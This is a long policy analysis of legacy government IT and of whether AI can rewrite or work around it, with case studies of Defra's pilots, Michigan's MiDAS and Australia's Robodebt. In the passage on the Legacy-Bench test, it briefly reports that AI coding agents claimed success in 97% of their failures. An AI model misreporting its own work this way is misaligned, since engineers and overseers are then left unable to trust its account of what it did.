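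Budget rules have the same effect. British departments have separate budgets for capital, which buys lasting assets, and for running costs, such as salaries and subscriptions. Modern software mostly needs money for running costs, because departments rent it and need permanent teams to keep improving it. But running costs made up only 43% to 46% of the new digital spending that officials examined in the 2020 and 2021 spending reviews, against a benchmark of 78% from the research firm Gartner. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because new spending includes more building work than a whole IT budget does. However, the managers DSIT interviewed agreed that capital was easier to get. HM Treasury found that departments had won capital funding for some projects, then discovered that the software was sold by subscription and struggled to move the money to running costs.

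Governments spend most of their IT budgets on upkeep and favour capital spending on new systems, but they neglect gradual improvements to existing ones. These improvements are easier to put off than payments to suppliers who keep old systems running, and they don't give ministers a launch to announce, as a new system does. The budget rules also encourage waste, because departments can count fees for outside workers as capital more easily than the pay of permanent staff. A digital contractor costs an average of £182,000 a year, three times as much as a permanent employee.

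Even when departments set money aside for repairs, they often spend it on something else. Half of the leaders in DSIT's survey said this happened frequently. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency, for example, delayed repairs to a high-risk vehicle system because it needed the money for an urgent change in the law. A senior NHS leader told DSIT that there was at least one round of cuts every year, and that the cuts always fell on the "fix the stack" work rather than on what ministers wanted. The choice is understandable, because an agency must comply with a new law by a set date, while an old system that still works will probably keep working in the short term.

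Departments also make a poor case for modernisation. Much of the benefit of replacing an old system is a lower risk of failure, which is hard to express as a return on investment. HM Treasury found that departments often used a ratio of benefits to costs when it would have been better to compare the cheapest ways of reducing the risk. It also found that major digital programmes finish without anyone evaluating whether they achieved their aims, so departments seeking money for new replacements have little evidence that earlier ones were worth it.

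American states have a similar problem. For *The modernization gap*, Bafundo (2026) reviewed all 50 states and interviewed 20 officials, and found that 22 states had a dedicated modernisation fund or programme, but that these generally pay for projects that are expected to end. States can often get millions of dollars to replace a system more easily than a few thousand to find out why it no longer works. Once the project money runs out, the new system stops improving and eventually becomes the next legacy system. Estonia tries to prevent this by estimating maintenance costs when it approves a new system, at 20% of the building cost over a five-year life.

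The British government has started to change its rules. In March 2025, HM Treasury proposed that departments should be able to bid for money to reduce technical risk without promising a cashable saving, and that large programmes should have to deal with the old systems they touch. It is also testing budgets that combine building and running costs, which it hopes to use widely by the 2027 spending review. The Government Digital Service and the Treasury are monitoring departments' accounts so that they can step in if departments spend repair money on other things, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025). This may protect money departments already have, but it doesn't help systems that have no repair budget.

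### When waiting makes sense

A department might argue that it is right to wait before replacing an old system. Large IT projects often go wrong, and AI tools for rewriting software are improving quickly, so the same replacement could be cheaper and safer in a few years.

Once finished, the invented £12 million project would save £3 million a year, so a two-year delay would cost £6 million in lost savings. Waiting would be worthwhile only if better tools cut the project's price by more than half. If the project has only an even chance of working, the expected saving falls to £1.5 million a year, the delay costs £3 million, and a price cut of more than 25% is enough. A high risk of failure therefore strengthens the case for waiting, but only if the tools improve, because otherwise the project would have the same price and risk two years later.

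The calculation leaves out that the old system gets harder to replace in the meantime, as the people who understand it retire and emergency changes build up. Bafundo calls this the "legacy IT trap", in which governments put off improvements because change is difficult, and the delay makes change more difficult. The managers of the American payroll system gave a shrinking supply of programmers as one reason to replace it now. Each year of delay also carries a small chance of a crisis like the pandemic, when old unemployment systems probably cost the American economy far more than replacing them would have.

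The case for delay is strongest for expensive rewriting of code, where the tools are changing fastest. It is much weaker for preparation, such as listing the systems, writing down the rules hidden in old programs, correcting records and agreeing on common identifiers. A department will need this preparation whichever tool it later chooses, and a project that starts with it is less likely to go wrong.

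A department that had good reasons to wait would decide what price or test result would trigger the work, keep the money in reserve, and prepare in the meantime. Most of the departments that auditors describe do not behave this way. Only three of the 11 most urgent American systems have complete modernisation plans, and half of the British leaders surveyed say repair budgets are often spent on other things. Most of the delay seems to result from short budgets and short ministerial careers, which cheaper tools alone will not change.

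## Can AI modernise the old systems or work around them?

Departments put off replacing old systems because the work is expensive and often goes wrong. If AI made replacement cheap, or gave officials most of the benefits of a new system while the old one stayed in place, departments would have much less reason to repair their systems before adopting AI. AI could rewrite the old programs, operate them through their screens as a clerk does, or turn letters and scanned forms into data that other software can use.

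### Rewriting old programs

Before engineers can replace an old program, they have to find out what it does. A language model can read the code and describe in plain English which records it uses, which rules it applies and what it sends to other systems. Engineers then run the old program on many inputs and keep the outputs as tests. The model writes a version in a newer language, runs the same inputs through it and corrects the code until the outputs match those of the old program.

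Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* describes a 2026 project of this kind. The French AI company moved 40,000 lines of Fortran, a language from the 1950s, to C++ for a European energy operator. The program had no tests or central documentation, so Mistral built software to compare the numerical results of the two versions and had AI agents document the old code. People reviewed the agents' work. Wisconsin's unemployment system has 8.6 million lines, 215 times as many.

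Documenting an old system can take up much of the time needed to modernise it. IBM's *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026) reports that APIS IT, which runs computer systems for the Croatian government, used IBM's AI tool to document mainframe jobs from the early 1990s ten times faster. Operators checked the descriptions and found them accurate, but IBM sells the tool and chose the example.

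Current models are good at translating code. Smith (2026) reports in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* that OpenAI's newest models mostly pass its COBOL migration tests. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tests whether models can rebuild working programs in another language. At the end of October, the best model scored 69.8%, and models from two other companies were about two points behind.

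A department can't use a benefits system when only 70% of it works, but a model that gets most of a program right leaves engineers much less to do, as long as they can find the errors. They can't rely on the agent's report to find them. *Legacy-Bench*, a test by Factory, which sells coding agents, found that the agent had reported success in 97% of failures. Factory tested models from early 2026, one of which scored only 18.1% on COBOL. Newer models fail less often, but engineers still need tests that don't depend on what the agent reports.

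American agencies have started using AI on old tax, benefits and defence systems, though they have published more plans than results. The Air Force is using language models to convert COBOL into Java (Stanley, *Air Force Business and Enterprise Systems Directorate Advances Code Modernization with AI*). The Social Security Administration expected an AI-assisted upgrade of its COBOL to take three years and cost about $1 billion, a person familiar with the plan told Insurance Journal (2025). Models have improved a lot since that April 2025 estimate, so the same work might now cost less.

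GAO reports that several AI tools at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, are meant to help staff understand and rewrite old code. The agency's main file on individual taxpayers connects to hundreds of other applications. One employee told Government Executive (2026) that managers were "shoving AI at us" but "they don't have the right tools for us yet." *Letter From Gwen S. Moore and Suzan K. DelBene* says the two members of Congress had earlier heard that the IRS was giving up on modernising its code in order to maintain the old systems.

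### The environment department's pilot

DSIT first piloted AI tools for repairing old code at the UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra). In May 2026 Emran Mian told the Public Accounts Committee that the pilot had completed nine months of work in four weeks.

The figure measures time spent on the work. It does not show whether the nine months was estimated or taken from a similar job, how many people took part, how many errors they missed, or whether any live service changed as a result. Officials choosing a first pilot would also probably pick a system that suited the tools.

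Defra's teams kept using the tools without DSIT's help and the department set up its own Legacy Application Programme, while DSIT extended the pilots to four more public bodies, according to Beyond the Vote. DSIT also closed some of its other AI pilots to speed up the replacement of outdated systems, which it called "our most urgent task" (Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026)). In April, a minister told the House of Lords that the code pilots were "extremely successful" but gave no figures (Parallel Parliament).

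Defra's programme goes further than translating code. According to Defra's *What is LAP?*, staff collect an application's source code, screenshots and transcripts of interviews with its users. AI combines these into a document setting out what the application does, why, and what a replacement would need. Defra's *AI-Enabled Legacy Modernisation Playbook* divides the process into eight steps. People review the source material and sign off the requirements, then an AI agent builds the replacement one feature at a time. A team working this way can leave out functions nobody uses and include rules that only the staff know. The build is the last of the eight steps, so moving live records and switching off the old application come afterwards.

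Defra's programmers are using AI more. Watson (2026), in *Building Defra’s software development profession for the AI age*, reports that the number of active users rose 11-fold from October 2025 and that monthly interactions rose from 780 to more than 10,000. But these figures measure only use of the tools. Between 2022 and 2025 Defra moved 137 legacy applications onto supported infrastructure, as part of a £312 million set of improvements (Civil Service World's *Defra strategy DG sets out priorities on tackling ageing IT*). A better test than the nine-month figure would be a similar count of the applications that Defra has rebuilt with AI and put into service, with the full cost of each.

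### What remains after the code

Amdahl's law limits how far faster coding can cut the cost of a replacement. Take the earlier invented replacement project with a price of £12 million. If coding is 30% of the cost and becomes ten times cheaper, the price falls to

£12 million × (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 10) ≈ £8.8 million

If coding is 60% of the cost, the price falls to about £5.5 million. That cut of more than half would have justified a two-year wait for better tools in the earlier example.

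Engineers also have to check that the old and new programs produce the same outputs. Rounding is a common source of differences. COBOL normally drops extra decimal places unless the programmer specifies rounding, so £100.567 becomes £100.56, while a careless translation might round it to £100.57. If a department made a million payments a week and half of them were a penny too high, it would overpay about £260,000 a year.

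Replaying old cases catches most such faults but can miss rare ones. If a department replays 10,000 randomly chosen claims and finds no differences, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than three claims in 10,000 would differ. Among a million claimants, that could still leave up to 300 people with the wrong award. A rule that affects one claimant in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the sample. AI can help by reading the code for unusual rules and writing a test for each.

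A model can find a strange rule in the code, but the code may not show whether the rule reflects a law, a deliberate concession or an old mistake. Experienced staff often know. The IRS is losing many of these people, and FedScoop reports that the agency's IT department has shrunk 42% under Trump. GAO found that the agency had no plan to close its gaps in AI skills, which makes its AI projects more likely to fail.

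Moving the data is a separate job. When a Defra project moved a database from Microsoft Access to a newer system, GitHub Copilot added identifier columns to tables that were meant to have none. The team had to instruct it to copy the original structure exactly, according to Defra's *Lessons Learned*. Copilot also put the word "Fake" in front of names in the test data, which made some of them too long for the database. Both faults were easy to fix, but if a surname in live records were shortened to fit, a claimant's record could fail to match one held elsewhere. Copying a database exactly also won't add shared identifiers if the original lacks them.

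DWP planned to finish rewriting its Severe Disablement Allowance service in December 2026, with every case moved across and every payment made through the new service, according to the UK government. That is a demanding test, but the allowance closed to new claims in 2001, so it is a fairly easy place to start. DWP hopes to use the same approach on other old systems.

Rewriting a program doesn't change which data the law allows it to read. AI could draft a data-sharing agreement in minutes, but officials must still agree to it, and sometimes Parliament must change the law.

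Staff then have to learn the new system. Two days of training for 5,000 caseworkers takes 10,000 working days, or about 45 years of one person's work.

*Lost in Translation* (Thomas, 2026) argues that translating code is different from modernising a platform. Thomas is an executive at IBM, which sells mainframes and would lose business if customers moved off them, but the distinction is sound. AI may still make some of the work beyond translating code cheaper, because it can also compare outputs, match records and write training materials. It is least likely to take over decisions about which rules are right, who may see the data and when a new system is safe enough to use for paying people.

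### More code than releases

Two 2026 studies of programmers measured how much extra code gets through the later stages of software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The company's count of code changes rose from 21 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By the researchers' cautious estimate, AI use raised each developer's output by about 46%, and company-wide trends account for the rest of the increase.

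The number of reviewers did not keep up with the number of changes, and each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share checked by AI reviewers rose from 19% to 84%. Reassuringly, the company did not reverse a larger share of its changes. But a software company often learns quickly that a change has failed, whereas DWP underpaid pensioners for years before it noticed.

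AI also helped less with older code. Developers' output rose by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% in earlier ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The older projects were not very old by government standards, since the company's core code dates from 2012. Because the newer projects also used more modern tools, He and colleagues could not separate the effect of the code's age from that of its technology. Their result suggests that AI will save less on maintaining an old system than on building its replacement. If so, a rewrite could also make later changes cheaper, because AI would help more with the new code.

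*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

| Activity | Multiple of the level without AI |
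|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Requests to merge changes | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app stores, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months.

They explain the gap by how poorly extra code substitutes for the human work that follows it, such as reviewing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that code cannot replace that work at all. For a single stage in which the two matter equally, this gives

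output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. This limit would be higher if AI could take over more of the reviewing and testing, which the estimate treats as human work.

The study leaves out software that organisations build for their own use, such as benefits systems. The gap could be wider for these systems, because a change that affects pension payments needs more checking than a new phone app. It could also be narrower, because a department replacing a system has a defined product to finish, while programmers on GitHub can use AI to start projects that nobody needs. Either way, a trial that reports only time saved on coding will probably overstate how much sooner a department gets its new system. The UK government's *Government coders using AI to each save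 28 days a year*, for example, reports that more than 1,000 technical staff saved almost an hour a day each.

### Operating the old screens

An AI agent can also use an old system as it is. It finds the fields in an image of the screen, types or clicks, and checks the next screen to see whether the entry worked. Defra was already using software robots on old systems in 2019, and *Getting robot help with legacy software* (Hunt and Green, 2019) said that "old software isn’t necessarily bad software." Robots of that period generally followed a fixed script and stopped when a screen changed or an unexpected message appeared. Current models can read a screen they have never seen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports record results for using computers and web browsers, but there is little published evidence on how such agents perform in government offices.

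A screen agent needs no API and no new system, so a department could start saving staff time within months. If staff spend 20 minutes retyping details for each of 200,000 claims a year, at £25 an hour, the work costs about £1.7 million a year. If an agent costs 50p a claim and a caseworker spends two minutes checking each one, the cost falls to about £270,000.

Mistakes would reduce that saving. If the agent got 1% of claims wrong and the checks missed them, 2,000 people a year could receive the wrong amount. Caseworkers make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is with their error rate. But an agent is more likely to repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

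The old system still has its other limits, such as updating only overnight and having no field for some of the facts that caseworkers need. Working through screens also suits single cases better than comparisons across a whole caseload. An agent that spends 30 seconds opening each record would need more than 8,000 hours to look at a million claimants. A hundred agents could do it in under four days, if the old system could cope with 100 extra users. A direct search of the database might take minutes.

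### Reading letters and scans

Some of the information departments need is in letters, handwritten forms and case notes. A language model can read a scanned letter and fill in a fixed set of fields, such as the sender's name, the date and the amount of a private pension. Ordinary software then checks that the date exists and the National Insurance number has the right format. Older scanning software worked best on standard forms, whereas a current model can interpret a pensioner's letter saying that her pension "went up by a tenner in April".

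This removes most of the typing. If staff take three minutes to enter each of 100,000 letters, the job takes 5,000 hours. If the software sends staff only the 10% of letters with the lowest confidence scores, they spend 500 hours. But if the software makes a mistake on 1% of the other 90,000 letters, 900 wrong entries go into the records. Staff could estimate the actual error rate by checking a random sample of the letters that the software processed alone.

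Before AI can extract information from paper records, someone has to scan them, as the Home Office plans to do with its registers of births, deaths and marriages. Even a perfect transcription can be out of date, so if a letter and a database disagree, the department must decide which is right. Extraction is therefore more useful for information held only on paper or in free text than for databases that contradict each other. If the main system has no suitable field for the results, the department will need another database and will have to connect it to the first.

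### Will agents keep old systems in use for longer?

A screen agent weakens the financial case for replacing the system it operates, because it already provides most of the staff savings that would have helped to pay for the replacement. Suppose a new system costs £12 million and would end the £1.7 million of retyping. The agent's effect on the case for buying it depends on how much the new system would also save in running costs.

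| Invented figures | Years to pay back, without an agent | Years to pay back, with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| New system saves £3 million a year in running costs | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| New system saves £0.5 million a year in running costs | 5.5 | 15.7 |

These periods start when the new system is ready. A department in the second row would probably keep its old system, and might be right to. If the old system is secure and engineers can still change it, an agent removes most of the reason to replace it.

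That reasoning fails for a system that nobody can repair. iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026) reported in December that a British government trial of AI had found more than 1,300 security flaws across 18 departments. Attackers can use AI to look for flaws too. A supplier can fix a system it still supports, but an unsupported system may stay vulnerable however well an agent uses it. Because the official scores for legacy risk do not track wasted staff time, the systems where agents save the most money may not be the ones that most need replacing. A department that judged its agents only by hours saved could easily keep a dangerous system running for another decade.

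Agents can also make replacement easier. A log of every screen an agent opens and every value it enters records in detail how the office works, and engineers can use it to write requirements for the new system. The same agent can enter past claims into test copies of the old and new systems so that engineers can compare the awards. To get these benefits without extending the life of a risky system, a department could approve the agent for a fixed term and put part of the savings towards the replacement.

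## Without reform, are the gains delayed or lost?

A department that uses AI agents to keep an old system running may get the larger gains from a new system years late, or never. The gain is delayed if the department eventually reaches the same annual benefit, and wholly or partly lost if it never does. For example, a department that could have saved £10 million a year but settles at £6 million has permanently lost £4 million a year.

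While a department is still waiting for gains, its results cannot show whether they are delayed or lost. A department that will see gains in year five may look the same in year four as one that never will, just as the dip in a J-curve does not show whether a rise will follow. A forecaster therefore has to ask what a delay costs and what could prevent the gains entirely.

### The cost of a delay

Even a gain that arrives in full is worth less if it arrives late. Economists allow for this with a discount rate, *r*, which makes £1 in *t* years' time worth 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t* today. A permanent benefit of *B* a year, starting a year from now, is then worth *B* ÷ *r*. Starting it *T* years later multiplies that value by (1 + *r*)^(−*T*), so the delay loses the share

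1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*T*)

Few IT systems last forever. If the benefit would end *N* years from now however late it started, the delay loses a larger share:

(1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*T*)) ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*N*))

British departments take their discount rate from HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the guidance they must follow when proposing significant spending. The standard rate was 3.5% until autumn 2026. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) break this down into 0.5% for impatience, 2% for the expectation that people will be richer later and value an extra pound less, and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. They recommended 3%, and the government adopted that rate in its Budget, the University of York (2026) reported.

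| Share of the benefit's value lost | At 3.5% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent benefit, five years late | 16% | 14% |
| Permanent benefit, ten years late | 29% | 26% |
| Benefit that ends 15 years from today, five years late | 39% | 38% |

The last row is probably the most realistic for software. South Australia's child protection system, for instance, is 17 years old and already past the end of its supplier's normal support.

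In pounds, a delay costs about the same under the new discount rate. Delaying a permanent saving of £1 million a year by five years costs about £4.5 million at either rate. But losing the saving altogether costs £33 million at 3%, compared with £29 million at 3.5%. These two figures ignore the lower rates that the Treasury has used for benefits more than 30 years away.

Even a small risk of permanent loss therefore matters. At a 3% annual discount rate, a 14% chance of losing a permanent gain reduces its expected present value as much as a certain five-year delay. If a department has a one-in-five chance of losing the gain and will otherwise get it five years late, the expected loss is 20% + 0.8 × 14%, or about 31% of the gain's present value.

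### How a gain can disappear for good

A department may buy a tool, fail to connect it to its records and give up. American agencies cancelled some of the Technology Modernization Fund's projects. DWP wrote off part of its first Universal Credit software but then built a second system that worked. An abandoned project usually wastes money and time, but the gain is lost only if the failure discourages managers from trying again or uses up the budget. Both examples involve new systems, and there is little evidence on how often agencies abandon AI tools or return to them.

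Staff may also absorb the time that a working tool saves without producing more. This loss is more likely to be permanent because nothing has visibly gone wrong. Managers tend to base next year's budget on this year's staffing, so after a few years the spare time becomes part of the normal workload. The American police departments that computerised without changing their management had no clear gain years later, which is stronger evidence of a lost gain than any cancelled project.

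Contracts and rigid designs can prevent gains too. If a supplier charges a council heavily for access to the council's own data, the council may be unable to use a better AI tool until the contract ends. A government may also have to switch off automation that has harmed people. Michigan's unemployment agency had trouble with both a rigid design and harmful automation.

### Michigan's fraud system

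In October 2013 the agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a modernisation project that cost $47 million. The agency wanted MiDAS to decide as much of each claim as possible without staff. According to the federal appeals court's ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, MiDAS used logic trees, in which each answer leads to a fixed next step, so it was not modern AI.

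MiDAS searched claimants' and employers' records for discrepancies. When it found one, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire through an online mailbox that many people no longer had reason to check. Claimants had ten days to reply, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020). Failing to reply or giving certain answers led to a finding of fraud. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could recover the money, plus penalties of four times the amount, from wages and tax refunds.

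Many of the discrepancies existed only because of how MiDAS calculated income. An earlier ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, described a formula that spread a person's total quarterly pay evenly over every week of the quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. The formula gives her $6,000 ÷ 13, or about $462, in every week, so she appears to have hidden that amount in each week of her claim.

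Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in less than two years, and that a state review of some of them found 93% were wrong. The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 cases that had involved staff. It had reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5%, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Many cases were wrong even when staff were involved, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap between 93% and 47.5% does not measure how much staff helped.

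Averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in the second group, or about a third of all the cases reviewed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly pay figures, which were often hard to get. Some claimants may have been hiding income, but the agency had no proof.

Other errors came from records that MiDAS could not access. GovTech's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press investigation, found signs that the agency had lost or corrupted data when it moved off the mainframe. The agency would not confirm or deny this. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had correctly reported quitting his job less than two months before MiDAS launched, but the agency still accused him of fraud. Faxed forms went into a separate document store that MiDAS could not read. In September 2014, a contractor reported that tasks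 left over from the old system made up 33% of the agency's workload.

Judges were already overturning findings for these reasons in spring 2014. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees but that the agency did not follow his advice. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a decision of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, notes that it is unclear which of two successive directors he told. The agency did not stop making automatic fraud decisions until August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. That November, the US Department of Labor formally ruled that the practice broke federal rules. The appeals court later ruled in favour of two supervisors, without deciding whether the agency's forms were constitutional.

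Staff have made the fraud decisions since then. Between January 2020 and December 2022, the agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and closed nearly all of them after a manual review, Michigan Capitol Confidential reported. Stopping the automatic decisions lost little real productivity because, although they took little staff time, most were wrong. The agency may have lost more by not building something better, such as software that gathers the evidence for staff to judge. Such software would need wage records that show which week the pay was for, and the agency agreed in a 2017 settlement to keep obtaining them, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017).

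MiDAS's design also limited what the agency could do in the pandemic, when Congress created new benefits with new conditions. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explained that MiDAS could handle fraud on these claims only for a few standard issues, such as undeclared pay, and not for issues specific to the new benefits. Bridge Michigan reported that the state awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS. The agency planned to launch the benefits half of the new system in 2026 (*MiUI Unemployment Update*), 13 years after it launched MiDAS.

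This is a long delay for ordinary claims, but for pandemic claims the whole gain is lost, because a tool that arrives after an emergency cannot save staff time already spent on it. In the formula, the delay *T* for these claims is at least as long as the benefit's life *N*.

### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its Department of Human Services built a scheme known as Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme averaged a person's annual income over 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then stopped work and claimed a benefit, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the claim.

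Irregular pay was common among the people most affected. In 2014, around 53% of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods, according to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

The main legal fault was treating the average as enough to prove a debt. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reported that the department had used averaging before, but that an annual total cannot establish what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The scheme in effect made recipients prove they did not owe the money. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the royal commission into Robodebt described it as "a system of business rules" that was "extremely rigid". Like MiDAS, it was not modern AI.

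The public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. The commission found that officials showed little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and that some colluded to hide that it was illegal. The ombudsman, the appeals tribunal and other watchdogs did not stop it, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

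The scheme cost far more than it saved. The commission estimated the total cost to the government at A$971 million and the net cost at A$565 million, according to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The savings were therefore about A$406 million, so the government spent about A$2.40 for every dollar it saved. In a case study, Roger Clarke puts the net cost at about A$3 billion.

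### Bad data, bad rules or weak oversight?

The two schemes had the same kinds of fault.

| | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Weekly pay and some old records missing; faxes unreadable | Annual income used where fortnightly income mattered |
| Rules | Average pay or an unanswered form could prove fraud | Average pay alone could prove a debt |
| Oversight | Internal warnings ignored; federal ruling came after the switch-off | Legal doubts hidden; watchdogs ineffective |

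Pay records for the right weeks or fortnights would have made averaging unnecessary, so better data might have prevented much of the harm. A rule requiring staff to have evidence for the actual period would have done the same without new data, because the agencies would have had to drop the cases they could not prove. Poor data limited what the agencies could safely automate, but the rules led them to accuse people when records had gaps, and weak oversight let this continue for years.

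The commission found that removing people from the process was a key factor in Robodebt's harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Michigan's second group of cases suggests that adding people is not enough if they follow the same rules and see the same incomplete records as the automated system.

Current AI would have fixed only some of these problems. A modern model could have read the faxed forms in Michigan, but no model can work out from a quarterly total which weeks a person worked. A more capable tool could also have made letters about nonexistent debts more convincing.

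Neither scandal ended automation in government. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a clear route to challenge them, published rules that experts can check, and a body to audit the systems. Australian governments have since automated more decisions. A reversal is therefore more likely to delay automation across a government than to end it. In the office that caused the harm, however, the loss may be permanent. Better software alone would not let Michigan reinstate automatic fraud findings, because the federal regulator objected to a computer making the finding at all.

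### When waiting wins

The commission estimated that Australia would have been A$565 million better off if it had never started Robodebt. Waiting can also be worthwhile when the technology works, because tools get cheaper and the department may soon replace whatever it buys today.

Suppose a department can buy a system now or in a year's time, and the system would work equally well and bring the same permanent annual benefit either way. It should wait if

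fall in price + one year's interest on today's price > one year's benefit

The left side is what the department gains by keeping its money for a year, and the right side is what it gives up. In the earlier example, a £12 million replacement would save £3 million a year. Interest at 3% is £0.36 million, so waiting is better only if the price falls by more than £2.64 million, or 22%, in the year. If an AI agent already does most of the staff work and the new system would save only £0.5 million a year, the price needs to fall by just over 1%. Because AI is making it cheaper to rewrite old programs, departments should probably delay many replacements with small benefits, but not those with large ones.

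A department can gain from buying an AI tool now even if a better one will soon replace it. Suppose a tool costs £2 million, saves £1 million a year, and will be obsolete in three years. At a 3% discount rate, its savings are worth £2.83 million today, which is more than it costs, so the department should buy it. If the tool will be obsolete in one year, its savings are worth only £0.97 million, and the department should wait. The comparison should also include anything the tool leaves behind, such as the benefit of corrected records or the drawback of a contract that is hard to leave.

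These sums hold only if a department that waits does eventually buy. Suppose that each year of waiting brings a 5% chance that a budget cut or a new minister cancels the £12 million project for good. A permanent saving of £3 million a year, discounted at 3%, is worth £100 million, or £88 million after the project's cost. With that much to lose, the price would have to fall by about 62% in a year, instead of 22%, to justify waiting.

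Waiting is riskier still for data that nobody is keeping. An agency that starts collecting weekly pay in 2030 will not be able to check a claim from 2027 unless the employer kept the figures. The investigation in Michigan found signs that some of the lost data could not be reproduced even through the old system. A department can put off some other work, such as matching duplicate records or reading old letters, without losing much, because better tools may make it cheaper.

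## What does this mean for forecasts of AI adoption and savings?

A forecast of AI savings should allow for gains that come late or never. Britain's best-known estimate has no date for when the gains would arrive. In January 2025, DSIT estimated that "full potential digitisation" could bring government over £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, or 4–7% of public spending. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called it "a £45bn jackpot", according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*.

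### Where the £45 billion comes from

A minister told the House of Lords in April 2025 that £36 billion of the total would come from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). These figures add up to £46 billion rather than the stated total, presumably because of rounding.

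In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Laura Gilbert, who set up the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, described how officials estimated some of the easier gains. They picked a task that software could automate, counted the people who do it, and worked out the time or money saved. Forecasts based on task exposure apply the same method to whole workforces. For example, if 200,000 staff cost £40,000 each a year and AI could do 30% of their work, the potential saving is £2.4 billion a year. Achieving that saving would require every office to be able to use the technology on every case.

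Gilbert called the £45 billion figure a reasonable guess and said several organisations had reached roughly the same one. Their agreement is weak support if they used similar methods, because they would probably have left out the same things.

The £36 billion is the lower of two estimates. Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, gave an upper estimate of £72 billion in a letter to the committee, Computer Weekly reported. This probably explains DSIT's range of 4–7% of public spending:

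£46 billion ÷ 4% ≈ £1,150 billion

(£72 billion + £4 billion + £6 billion) ÷ 7% ≈ £1,170 billion

"Over £45 billion" appears to be the bottom of a range that goes up to £82 billion, because both ends imply nearly the same level of public spending.

Clark's letter also said that using AI to streamline services could cut "baseline spend" by 31%. The Copilot trial's generous estimate of 26 minutes saved a day would be only about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. AI connected to a department's data and IT systems could save far more than Copilot does, but the department would have to build those connections first.

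Officials studied only part of the public sector in detail and scaled up the results. The minister in the Lords said the detailed analysis covered the civil service, while Clark's letter said it covered central government, the NHS and the police. The difference matters because civil servants do more paperwork than most public employees, so scaling up from them alone could overstate the savings. For example, if 500,000 office staff could each save time worth £8,000 a year, the total would be £4 billion. Applying the same figure to five million other public employees would add £40 billion, but if those employees spend only a quarter as much time on routine paperwork, their savings would be £10 billion. The officials also used case studies, which may have corrected some of this error.

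Clark's letter gave no "specific timeframe for realisation", and the government had not worked out the cost, saying only that it would be substantial. Ministers expected a "sizable proportion" of the benefits to be cashable but did not say how much. A peer then asked for a breakdown by department, the split between cash and other benefits, and the investment needed. The government declined in May 2025, saying that the estimate was meant to show "the value at stake", according to Parallel Parliament.

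### Long-term potential

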